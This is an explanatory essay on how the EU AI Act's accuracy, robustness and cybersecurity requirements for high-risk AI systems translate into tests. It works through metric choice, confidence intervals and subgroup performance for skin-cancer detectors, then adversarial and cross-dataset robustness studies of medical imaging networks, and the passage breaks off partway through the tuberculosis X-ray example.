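# Measuring the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems, and why standard methods are lacking

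## What has to be measured, and for whom

An AI system is software that infers from its inputs what output to produce, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. Before a hospital or a bank relies on one, somebody has to show how well it performs. Accuracy, in the broad sense, is how well the system does the task its developer designed it for. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when inputs or conditions change. Cybersecurity is how well it resists people who try to alter its behaviour or outputs or to extract its data.

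The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also makes these properties legal requirements, as part of the strict duties it places on "high-risk" systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. Some systems are products, or safety components of products, that other EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Others pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in areas that the Act lists, including education, employment and law enforcement. Tools that rate people's creditworthiness or help decide university admissions are high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as whoever develops a system and places it on the market under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it professionally.

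### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

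For robustness, paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within it or in its surroundings, particularly where it interacts with people or other systems. A provider may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup that takes over when a component fails. If a system keeps learning after its release, its own biased outputs can end up in the data it learns from next, so the provider must also remove that risk or reduce it as far as possible.

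Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. It requires the system to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It also lists attacks specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, and in model poisoning, the attacker tampers with pre-trained components used in training. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model err. Confidentiality attacks extract information about the training data or the model. The list ends with "model flaws", a term for which Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart in machine-learning research. They also suggest a test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI, which is to imagine replacing the model with fixed rules written by a human expert and ask whether the vulnerability would disappear. Data poisoning would disappear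 because the rules are not learned from training data, but a stolen administrator password would still work.

The Act does not define accuracy. In machine learning the word usually means the share of predictions that are correct (statistical accuracy), but paragraph 3 refers to accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics", in the plural. Nolte and colleagues therefore take accuracy to be a goal that various metrics can measure, with the choice left to the provider. This reading seems right because Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the share of correct predictions can be a poor guide to that.

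It is harder to say what level of performance is enough. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle, which paragraph 4 makes more specific for robustness by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires only that they be "resilient" to attack. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly stricter duty for robustness, perhaps because faults are mostly within the provider's control and attackers are not. This reading is plausible, but an engineer cannot derive a maximum failure rate from either phrase. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers two points of reference, the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. "Consistently" is no clearer. Nolte and colleagues discuss low variance of a metric over time as one possible interpretation, but a system that always performs poorly would also have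 low variance.

### Who receives the results

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give the deployer the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use it. A hospital should thus be able to find out whether the stated figures hold for its own scanners and patients.

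National authorities need more thorough information, as do notified bodies, the independent assessors that the law requires for some products. The provider compiles technical documentation for them, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. The provider must describe the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data, name the metrics, and attach test logs and reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. It must also state the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose and the accuracy for specific groups. An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows smaller firms to supply all this in a simplified form.

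Point 4 of the annex is a single line, and probably the most demanding one on measurement. It requires the provider to describe why the performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system, so reporting a good score is not enough.

The annex is vaguer about cybersecurity. It has a separate entry for "cybersecurity measures put in place", which a provider might fill with access controls and encryption without reporting any attempt to attack the system. But the entry on metrics also covers the Act's "other relevant requirements", and Article 13 presupposes a level of cybersecurity that somebody has tested. The provider therefore seems to be required to report a result as well as list its precautions, though the annex doesn't specify what form the result should take.

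### Metric, test method, acceptance threshold, benchmark

People often use these four terms interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about AI testing comes from that. Take a camera system that recognises stop signs. (Vehicles come under their own legislation, which is to take over requirements corresponding to those of the Act, so the example is here for its logic.)

A metric is a quantity that a tester computes from test results. For example, recall is the share of real positives that the system finds. If a car passes 1,000 stop signs and its system recognises 970 of them, recall is 97%.

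That figure means little without the test method, which is the full written procedure that produced it. The method specifies which signs to use, the distance, speed and lighting, the number of passes, what counts as recognition, and how the tester calculates and reports the result. If the tester repeated the drive at dusk, recall might fall to 85% with the same system and metric, because the method had changed.

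An acceptance threshold is the value that the system must reach to pass, say 98%. Setting it requires a judgement about how many missed signs are tolerable, so it cannot be derived from measurements alone. The decision threshold is a separate setting inside the system, the score above which the model reports a sign. Lowering the decision threshold usually raises recall but also produces more false alarms.

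A benchmark is a test that many developers use to compare their systems, typically a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. Its method suits comparison but may not suit a particular use. For example, a sign recogniser could score highest on a benchmark of daylight photographs, but that result would not show how well it works in a northern winter.

Article 15 refers to benchmarks and measurement methods in paragraph 2 and to metrics in paragraph 3. It defines the acceptance threshold only with the word "appropriate".

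### The model is only part of the system

An AI system consists of a trained component, the model, together with its sensors, software, safeguards and users. Machine-learning researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 applies to systems, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component individually and derive the system's performance from the combined results. The wording of paragraph 5 supports this, since it lists training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately. But the results cannot simply be added together, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that components can depend on one another. Suppose the sign recogniser misses 30 signs in 1,000, and the car also carries a map on which 100 of those 1,000 signs are missing. If the failures are unrelated, the car overlooks about 3 signs. If the map is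 out of date at exactly the rebuilt junctions where the signs also look unusual, the number could be as high as 30. The component figures are the same in both cases, so the difference can only be measured by testing the whole car.

### Two meanings of "validation"

To a developer, validation is a stage in building a model. Article 3 defines validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and for tuning the settings that training does not itself learn, such as how long the training should run. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation, to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market. The separation matters because a developer who tunes a model by comparing twenty versions on the same 1,000 images and keeping the best one has partly selected for luck on those images, and needs new images to find out how good that version is.

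In engineering and product safety, validation means showing that a finished system suits its intended purpose. The Act appears to use the word this way in Article 13, which refers to the performance against which a system has been "tested and validated", but Article 3 defines only validation data, not validation itself. The Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use. So even a good result on separate testing data may fall short of validation in the engineering sense, for example if all the data came from one hospital and the provider plans to sell the system to fifty.

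### One stop sign, two tests

A car's recognition system may miss a stop sign because snow covers the lower half, or because someone has put white tape over the same half to make cars miss it. Machine-learning researchers would call both failures of robustness, non-adversarial with the snow and adversarial with the tape. The EU AI Act covers the snow under robustness, in Article 15(4), and the tape under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). Nolte and colleagues explain that the distinction depends on whether someone intended to cause the failure.

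Snow and tape therefore need very different tests. For snow, the tester measures recall on a representative sample of signs affected by winter weather. For tape, the tester decides how much tape an attacker may use and whether the attacker can practise on a copy of the model, then searches for the arrangement that does the most damage. Averaging over random strips of tape would be nearly useless, because attackers do not place tape at random. A single weakness, such as relying too heavily on the lower half of the sign, may therefore appear as a modest loss in the robustness report and as near-total failure in the cybersecurity report, and the teams who write the two reports may never compare them. The classification also depends on intention, which a camera cannot record. If a teenager puts up the same tape as a joke, with no thought of cars, the case presumably moves back to paragraph 4,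 even though the model receives an identical image.

The division between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly new. Nolte and colleagues trace it to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds had included resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and Recital 27 of the final Act still does. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does not make this division, since its definition of a cyber threat covers accidents as well as attacks, but a certificate under that law can still count towards the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act.

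Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on perturbed data, and they treat a smaller drop as better. This can favour a less accurate system. If one sign recogniser's recall falls from 97% to 90% in snow and another's falls from 80% to 78%, the second counts as more robust, yet it misses more than twice as many signs in snow. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may also look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, and they call for research into "robustness hacking", the practice of choosing metrics that make a model look more robust.

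### How a standard would turn the wording into a test

According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws since 1985 have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. Under *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who uses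 another method must describe it in detail in the technical documentation. If the standards are not ready on time, the European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission to issue common specifications with the same legal effect, and a provider who departs from those must justify a solution that is at least equivalent. The standards are late, which is partly why the European Union has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

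The Act's drafters knew that methods of measurement were missing. Article 15(2) instructs the Commission to encourage their development, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities, and Recital 74, in the European Commission's edition, compares them with the EU's existing law on measuring instruments. The instruction is soft ("encourage, as appropriate"), and it names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which has to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics". The comparison with measuring instruments is also a little optimistic, because a kilogram is the same in a bakery and a pharmacy, whereas good performance depends on what the system is for. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper on Articles 13 and 15, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty because a single article has to cover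 very different techniques in very different uses.

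## A skin-cancer detector and the choice of accuracy metrics

The EU AI Act leaves providers to choose their own accuracy metrics and justify the choice. Software that looks for melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths, shows why the choice matters. *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (Associated Press, 2025) describes DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses smartphone photographs of skin lesions. The 99.8% figure was for "ruling out cancer". But melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that output "no melanoma" for everyone would be right about as often.

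Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, start from this problem and identify four choices involved in deciding whether a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what metric values to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is technical in form but also involves a judgement about which errors are tolerable. They expect the coming standards to leave most of that judgement to providers.

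### Choosing the metrics

A test on lesions with a known diagnosis produces four counts. True positives (TP) are melanomas the detector reports as melanoma, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas it misses. False positives (FP) are other lesions it reports as melanoma, and true negatives (TN) are other lesions it correctly reports as not melanoma. Most of the usual metrics are calculated from these counts.

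| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all predictions that are correct |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of melanomas that the detector finds |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of other lesions that it clears |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of its alarms that are melanoma |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | Average of the success rates on the two classes |
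| F-score | (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) | Precision and recall in one number |
| AUROC | P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻) | Chance that a melanoma outscores another lesion |

In the F-score, a β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. The common version, F1, uses a β of 1. In the AUROC formula, s⁺ is the model's score for a randomly chosen melanoma, and s⁻ is its score for a randomly chosen lesion that isn't a melanoma. AUROC therefore measures how well the model ranks lesions across all decision thresholds. It doesn't measure how many melanomas the model will miss at the threshold a hospital uses.

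Suppose that 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma. Software that outputs "no" for everyone is right 9,980 times, so it has a statistical accuracy of 99.8% and a recall of 0. A detector with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% finds 18 of the 20 but also raises 499 false alarms. Its statistical accuracy is 94.99%, lower than that of the software that always outputs "no". Its precision is 3.5%, because 18 of the 517 people it flags have melanoma.

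Now suppose a clinic uses the same detector on patients whose doctors have already seen something suspicious, and 10% of them have melanoma. Among 10,000 such patients, the detector finds 900 of the 1,000 melanomas and raises 450 false alarms. Its precision is now 66.7%, even though the model is the same.

| | "No" for everyone, 20 melanomas | Detector, 20 melanomas | Detector, 1,000 melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
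| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 94.99% | 94.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| F1 | 0% | 6.7% | 76.6% |

The difference comes from the prevalence, π, which is the share of people tested who have the disease:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A precision figure therefore means little unless the provider also states the prevalence. NICE's *Committee discussion*, a document from the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the National Health Service (NHS), puts the prevalence among urgent skin-cancer referrals in the UK at 6% for all skin cancers together. The example also probably overstates the detector's performance in the clinic, because it assumes that specificity stays at 95% there. A harmless mole that has already worried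 a doctor probably looks more like melanoma than an ordinary mole does, so more false alarms are likely.

The same reversal occurs in real data. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports on DERM's use at two English hospitals. Skin Analytics staff contributed to the study. In West Suffolk, the newer of two versions flagged all 18 melanomas among 642 lesions, along with 122 lesions that were not melanoma. Its statistical accuracy for melanoma was therefore 81.0%, whereas software that output "no" for every lesion would have scored 97.2%.

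The 99.8% in the headline may well be a different metric. The phrase "ruling out" suggests negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are free of cancer, or TN / (TN + FN). This metric also depends on prevalence. In the population of 10,000, the software that outputs "no" for everyone has a negative predictive value of 99.8%. In a clinic where 6% of patients have cancer, its negative predictive value would be only 94%, so a figure of 99.8% would be informative there.

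### What each error costs

Statistical accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight. A false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary examination, while a missed melanoma can leave a dangerous cancer untreated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss representing this difference by multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a factor U. If U is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed melanoma, a detector's total penalty is U × FN + FP, where FN is the number of missed melanomas and FP is the number of false alarms.

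In the population of 10,000, the weighted errors add up to 20U for the software that outputs "no" for everyone and 2U + 499 for the detector. The detector is therefore worth using only if U is above 499/18, or about 28, which is also the number of false alarms it raises for each melanoma it finds. In the clinic, the threshold is 0.5. Most people would probably put U well above 0.5, but whether it is above 28 is less clear, and testing the detector on more patients won't settle that.

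Reporting a standard metric implicitly sets a value for U. For statistical accuracy, U is 1. For balanced accuracy, U is the number of other lesions divided by the number of melanomas, which is 499 in the general population and 9 in the clinic. So a provider who reports balanced accuracy in both settings gives a missed melanoma about 55 times as much relative weight in the general population as in the clinic, probably without noticing.

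The costs also determine where to put the decision threshold. Suppose the model's score is a reliable probability p, so that 5% of the lesions with a score of 5% turn out to be melanoma. Clearing a lesion then has an expected cost of p × U, and reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Reporting is the cheaper option when

p > 1 / (1 + U)

The threshold is 50% when U is 1 and about 3.4% when U is 28. DERM works on a similar principle. According to Thomas and colleagues, it outputs the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. It can therefore classify a lesion as melanoma even when the lesion is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth.

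### Balancing several metrics

Providers often combine metrics into one score to rank systems. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what such a score can hide. The study compared an open-source detector, ADAE, with dermatologists at eight German university hospitals. The dermatologists photographed 1,910 lesions that they suspected of being melanoma, recorded their diagnoses and removed the lesions. Pathologists then determined what each lesion was. The researchers used one hospital's lesions to set the detector's decision threshold, which left 1,571 for the test, including 653 melanomas.

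ADAE and the dermatologists had similar balanced accuracy, at 0.798 and 0.781, but made different errors. ADAE missed 51 melanomas and raised 300 false alarms, while the dermatologists missed 174 and raised 158. This gave ADAE a recall of 92.2% and a specificity of 67.3%, against 73.4% and 82.8% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists had the higher statistical accuracy, at 78.9% against 77.7% for ADAE. ADAE's errors are preferable if a missed melanoma is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

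This doesn't show that ADAE would have saved 123 more patients. The dermatologists removed every lesion in the study, including those they had diagnosed as harmless, so the melanomas they misdiagnosed were removed anyway. The data also exclude any melanoma that no dermatologist found suspicious.

Heinlein and colleagues also suggest combining the detector with the dermatologists, because at least one of the two was right about 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. However, no simple rule achieves both figures, because the clinic would need to know in each case which of the two to believe. If the clinic acts whenever either reports melanoma, recall is 95.4%, but their counts imply that specificity falls to 59.4%. If it acts only when both report it, specificity is 90.7%, but recall falls to 70.1%.

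The F-score is even harder to interpret. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β changes the balance between precision and recall non-linearly, so even a developer who knows how much more recall should matter can't easily choose the right β, and an outsider can't easily infer the developer's priorities from the score. A weighted sum is more transparent. Reporting each metric separately is better still, though somebody still has to weigh the metrics against each other when deciding what value of each to accept.

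DERM's update shows why separate figures help. In Birmingham, the specificity for deciding which lesions need referral rose from 49.4% to 73.4%, and recall for cancers did not fall. But recall for all lesions that needed referral, including precancerous ones, fell from 93.4% to 87.4%. The intervals around those two recall figures do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hospital would need to know about this trade-off between specificity and recall, though it might well accept it.

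### Measuring on the right lesions, and enough of them

A metric measures the system's performance on the lesions in the test set, so the provider has to show that these resemble the lesions the system will meet in use. An easily overlooked problem arises when photographs of the same patient end up in both the training and test data, because the test then no longer measures how well the model does on new patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the data by patient, though that makes it harder to balance the test set for properties of individual lesions.

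A threshold chosen at one hospital can perform differently at others. Heinlein and colleagues chose theirs so that recall exceeded 85% at one hospital. At the other seven, recall was 92.2%, but there were more false alarms. At one of those seven, specificity was only 33.3% and AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.921 at the others combined. Patients at that hospital were somewhat older and had larger lesions and more unpigmented ones, which may explain the poor result.

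Even a representative test set gives only an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of relevant cases. In the population of 10,000, recall rests on 20 people. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p̂ measured on n cases, Wilson's version of it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

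If the detector finds 18 of 20 melanomas, the confidence interval for its recall is about 70% to 97%, so it might miss anywhere from one melanoma in 33 to nearly one in three. The interval for statistical accuracy in the same test is only about 94.5% to 95.4%, because it is calculated from all 10,000 people. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise a test on 10,000 people and still know very little about the detector's recall.

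A common alternative is bootstrapping, in which the tester repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and measures how much the metric varies. Heinlein and colleagues did this 1,000 times. But bootstrapping understates the uncertainty when a detector finds every melanoma in a small group. If DERM found all 18 in West Suffolk, every redrawn set also has a recall of 100%, so there appears to be no uncertainty. Thomas and colleagues give an interval of 82.4% to 100%, which matches the result of Wilson's formula.

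### Patients who differ from the average

A detector can perform well overall but poorly for some patients. ADAE had a recall of 93.0% for pigmented lesions and 37.5% for unpigmented ones, although the unpigmented group was small. It detected 72% of the melanomas up to 6 mm across (55 of 76) and 96% of those over 15 mm. Missing small melanomas is a serious weakness in a tool for early detection, because they are often early ones.

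The study gives almost no evidence about dark skin. Only five of the 1,571 test lesions came from people with skin types V or VI, the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists commonly use. One of those five lesions was a melanoma. ADAE detected it, so the results list a recall of 100% for type V, but Wilson's interval for one out of one runs from 21% to 100%.

Pooled evidence suggests that detectors do worse on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found an AUROC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI across six studies. Heinlein and colleagues' data showed the opposite trend, with 0.865 for type I and 0.985 for type IV, but their type IV group contained only nine melanomas. The pooled result seems the better guide, although it doesn't show how any particular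 detector will perform.

Small groups can also make a difference look more exact than it is. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) reports a test of a general-purpose model from 2024 on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* gives the model's recall for melanoma as 100% for skin types I and II (confidence interval 57–100%), 29% for types III and IV (8–64%), and 43% for types V and VI (16–75%). Wilson's formula produces those intervals for 5 out of 5, 2 out of 7 and 3 out of 7, so the comparison probably rests on 19 melanomas. The results are a reason to worry about recall on darker skin, but they can't establish the size of the gap.

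The choice of groups matters, because a test set can contain the right share of women and of black patients and still have hardly any black women. The scale used to classify skin matters too. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* concludes that Fitzpatrick type is not a proxy for skin tone, and finds that another scale better captures differences in a melanoma model's scores. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends that researchers choose their subgroups in advance and report an interval for each. Choosing in advance would also stop them from searching for a favourable grouping afterwards.

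In one study of DERM, none of the participants had black skin, and in another, 1% did. In its *Recommendations*, NICE allows the NHS to use DERM while researchers gather more evidence, but because of this gap it asks for a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Subgroup figures still don't show how far to trust a prediction about one patient. In the population of 10,000, two detectors could each find 18 melanomas and raise 499 false alarms, yet miss melanomas in different people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert et al., 2026) studies predictive multiplicity, where models of similar accuracy make different predictions for the same individual. These differences can result from choices as arbitrary as the random seed a developer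 uses in training.

To measure it, they start from a "Rashomon set", which contains every model whose statistical accuracy is within a margin ε of the best. For a given person, n₁ of these models predict "yes" and n₀ predict "no", and the conflict ratio is

min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. Since developers usually can't find every good model, Frohnapfel and colleagues approximate the set by training a few hundred models with different settings on resampled data. On COMPAS, a US dataset about criminal reoffending, 500 such models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people. An exhaustive search found over two million simple decision trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52%.

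These percentages overstate how arbitrary a typical prediction is. They use a δ of 0, so they include every person for whom even one model disagrees with the rest. The margin ε can also be wide. In an experiment on US employment data, the best model had an accuracy of 77.6% and ε was 0.1, so a model with an accuracy of 67.6% counted as comparable. Few buyers would consider those two models comparable. A conflict ratio of 0 also doesn't mean that a prediction is right. If every model were trained on an archive with few unpigmented melanomas, they might all miss the same patient's melanoma.

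Still, the basic observation holds for melanoma. ADAE and the dermatologists had nearly equal balanced accuracy, but Heinlein and colleagues' counts imply that the two disagreed on 453 of the 1,571 lesions, or 29%. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the conflict ratio, so that a person can review disputed cases more closely. They base this on the Act's references to performance for "specific persons". That may read too much into the phrase, which could mean kinds of people. They also accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act requires.

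### Setting the acceptance threshold

How accurate a skin-cancer detector has to be depends on how it is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those examinations would have to outperform the dermatologists, whereas software that supplemented visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate and still be useful. Even "as good as a dermatologist" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the average dermatologist or the best one, and to one metric or all of them.

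In one study of DERM that NICE reviewed, recall for cancer was 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person, but DERM's specificity was 45.0%, against 77.4% for the dermatologists. In another, DERM's recall was 94.0% and that of dermatologists working from photographs was 97.0%, with similar specificity. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM had lower recall than the dermatologists, but acknowledged that this is weaker than evidence of equal recall, because neither study tested for equivalence. The confidence interval for DERM's 94.0% recall extends down to 84.7%.

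Whether a detector meets a fixed target also depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. Skin Analytics set DERM's decision thresholds to achieve a recall of at least 95% for melanoma. The newer version found 18 out of 18 melanomas in West Suffolk and 58 out of 58 in Birmingham, so it passes at both hospitals if the estimate has to reach 95%. If the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach 95%, it fails at both, with 82.4% and 93.8%. If the hospitals are pooled, the lower end for 76 out of 76 is 95.2%, and it passes again. Whoever sets the target therefore has to fix the rule before seeing the results. The level of the target matters too. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026), under a headline about "high accuracy", reports a melanoma recall of 93.7% for the related device DERM+, which would fail a 95% target but pass a 90% one.

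### Whether the choices are moral as well as technical

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that even the factor U contains the moral assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Some ethicists reject this assumption.

A decision analyst could reply that every decision threshold already implies such a weighing. If a clinic refers every lesion with a score above 3.4%, it behaves as though a missed melanoma were as bad as 28 false alarms. The clinic makes this trade-off even if nobody states the number, but the trade-off is then harder to see. Health services also make such comparisons openly. For DERM, NICE's committee accepted the outline of an economic model that includes both costs and the long-term health consequences of misdiagnosing basal cell carcinoma, another type of skin cancer.

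I think this reply is right about the trade-off, but it doesn't make the choice purely technical. Somebody has to choose U before decision analysis can turn it into a threshold, and a patient, a hospital manager and a provider might each choose a different value. A single U also ignores who bears the harm. If a detector misses two melanomas, the calculated harm is the same whether the two patients are a random pair or both belong to a group that doctors already diagnose late. An analyst can add a weight for fairness, but somebody has to choose that weight too. Decision analysis does provide a stated number that patients and regulators can dispute, which is hard to do with an F-score.

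### A video filter and a shoplifting detector

The harm from errors can differ so much between uses that the same results are good in one and unacceptable in another. One hypothetical system blocks unsuitable videos in an app for small children, and another uses cameras to alert security guards to shoplifters. Each screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real positives, and has two possible settings.

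| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99.95% |
| Positives missed | 1 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | about 5 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| F1 | 9.1% | 64.5% |

For the video filter, the sensitive setting is clearly better. It lets one unsuitable video through, and although it blocks 1,980 harmless ones, children still have 7,920 left to watch. The main metric should be recall, with a minimum specificity so that the filter doesn't empty the app. It would also make sense to weight each missed video by how often children watch it, because a popular video can do more harm than many that are rarely watched.

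In the shop, guards using the sensitive setting would stop 1,980 innocent customers to catch 99 thieves. The shop loses some goods when it misses a theft, but a false accusation humiliates a customer and may be unlawful. Precision therefore matters more here, as does the number of innocent people stopped per 10,000 customers, which the shop should also report by ethnic group. No single aggregate metric is highest at the right setting for both systems. Balanced accuracy is higher at the sensitive setting in both cases, and F1 is higher at the cautious one.

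Even these choices depend on what happens after an alarm. If the guard only walks over and offers help, a false alarm does little harm and the shop can accept many more. If the video filter deletes videos from a public platform instead of hiding them from small children, each false alarm harms the person who made the video, so precision matters there as well.

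## Two disease detectors that need different robustness tests

A shoplifting detector and a children's video filter need different accuracy metrics because their errors do different harm. Robustness also depends on the use, as well as on what the tester decides to change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two published studies of neural networks that read medical images. One network reads slides of kidney tumours, and the researchers tested it by deliberately altering the images. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the researchers tested it by switching from Chinese to American data. The two tests have little in common except that both teams compared AUROC before and after the change.

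### Kidney tumours under attack

The kidney network sorts renal cell carcinomas into three subtypes. Tamponi and colleagues describe it as detecting cancer, which isn't quite right, because every patient in the study already had renal cell carcinoma. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained it on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and tested it on 249 patients from Aachen. They cut each slide into small tiles, standardised the colours, picked 100 tiles at random and averaged the network's predictions over them.

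The researchers compared ResNet, a convolutional network that builds up its analysis of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The main attack used the network's parameters to find small pixel changes that would increase its error. The researchers repeated the experiment with two subtypes of stomach cancer.

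| AUROC | No attack | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The two designs scored almost the same on unaltered kidney slides, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no reason to prefer either. Random scores produce an AUROC of 0.5, so ResNet did worse than guessing under the strong attack. On stomach cancer, it ranked essentially every pair of patients in the wrong order. An attacker can cause this by altering each image to push the model towards the wrong answer. Accidental noise would be unlikely to do so, because it scrambles the ranking and pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

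Even the strong attack was probably invisible. A doctor who looked at altered tiles began to notice the noise only at more than 100 times that strength, although this test involved only one doctor and three tiles.

Training ResNet on attacked images restored most of the performance it had lost. Its AUROC for kidney tumours under the strong attack rose to 0.932, and on unaltered slides it fell only from 0.960 to 0.954. However, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that this defence requires precise knowledge of the attack. They recommend vision transformers instead, for their "inherent protection". That now looks too optimistic, since *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes effective attacks on vision transformers, including some that exploit how these networks relate distant patches.

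### Chest X-rays from another country

Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, trained a convolutional network called Inception V3 on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. The dataset is small, with 326 normal images and 336 with signs of tuberculosis, according to *Annotations of Lung Abnormalities in Shenzhen Chest X-ray Dataset*. The researchers kept 10% of these, or about 66 images, for testing. AUROC was 0.985 on the training images, 0.850 on the test images, and 0.705 on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

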